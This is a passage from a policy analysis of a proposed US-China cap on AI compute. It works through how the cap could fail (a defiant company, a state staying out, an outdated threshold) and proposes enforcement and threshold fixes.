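thezvi pointed out that xAI was the one leading lab conspicuously missing from the letter's signatories. Suppose an American company with yearly revenue of $60 billion is using 200,000 H100-equivalents for experiments when the limit starts, and refuses to cut back. The law covers it whether it agrees or not, so the consequence is the component that fails first. The company asks a court to suspend the shutdown order and carries on. The weekly fine is $600 million, or $7.8 billion over 13 weeks, and a company that thinks a three-month lead is worth $20 billion will pay it.

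China may suspend its own limit after 30 days, so one company could end the whole arrangement. To prevent this, the law could keep the order in force during the appeal and require a ruling within 14 days, for a total of 19 days including the five days' warning. The Commerce Department would also need the power to make cloud providers cut off the chips the company rents, and to send inspectors to switch off the chips it owns.

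### If a leading state stays out

If China stays out, the terms of participation fail first and the limit never takes effect. The United States could still fund CAISI, register chips and require incident reports. It could also impose a shorter limit by itself. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the US lead is six to eight months, a 90-day limit would use up three-eighths to half of it.

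Fist and colleagues think that tighter export controls, better protection against theft and measures to stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models could extend the lead to more than two years. That would allow a longer pause. But these measures might also make China less willing to join, unless Washington said which controls it would lift in return.

The example agreement has a bigger problem if the United States stays out, because most of the leading developers are American. Other governments could still prepare. Fist and colleagues suggest that countries with national AI institutes work together on verification and on guidelines for automated research. That would give them tested methods to offer if the United States later decided to join, but they could not slow the leading labs.

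### If the threshold goes out of date within a year

The act required will be the first component to fail, because its number goes out of date even if everybody complies. If training becomes three times as efficient in a year, a developer with 50,000 H100-equivalents can then do what took 150,000 when the agreement was written. Fist and colleagues think efficiency may be rising tenfold a year or more. At tenfold, the same developer could do what took 500,000.

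The simplest fix is to make the limit fall by two-thirds every year unless both governments agree on another figure. It would drop to about 16,700 after one year and 5,600 after two. But if efficiency rose tenfold in one year, the limit would have to be 5,000 by the end of that year. The governments could adopt the treaty draft's emergency power, which would let officials lower the limit immediately for 30 days while both governments decided whether to keep the change. Capability tests also go out of date, so the evaluators would need 20 new research projects for every round.

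The checks will also eventually fail if the limit keeps falling. The commentary on the treaty draft says intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. A hidden cluster of 9,000 adds only 18% to a limit of 50,000, but it nearly triples the computing power available to a developer under a limit of 5,000. If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, the limit would have to fall below 10,000 after about eight months. If it improves threefold a year, that would take about a year and a half. The governments would then have to search for much smaller clusters, restrict the research that makes training more efficient, or accept that the limit could only give them time to prepare.
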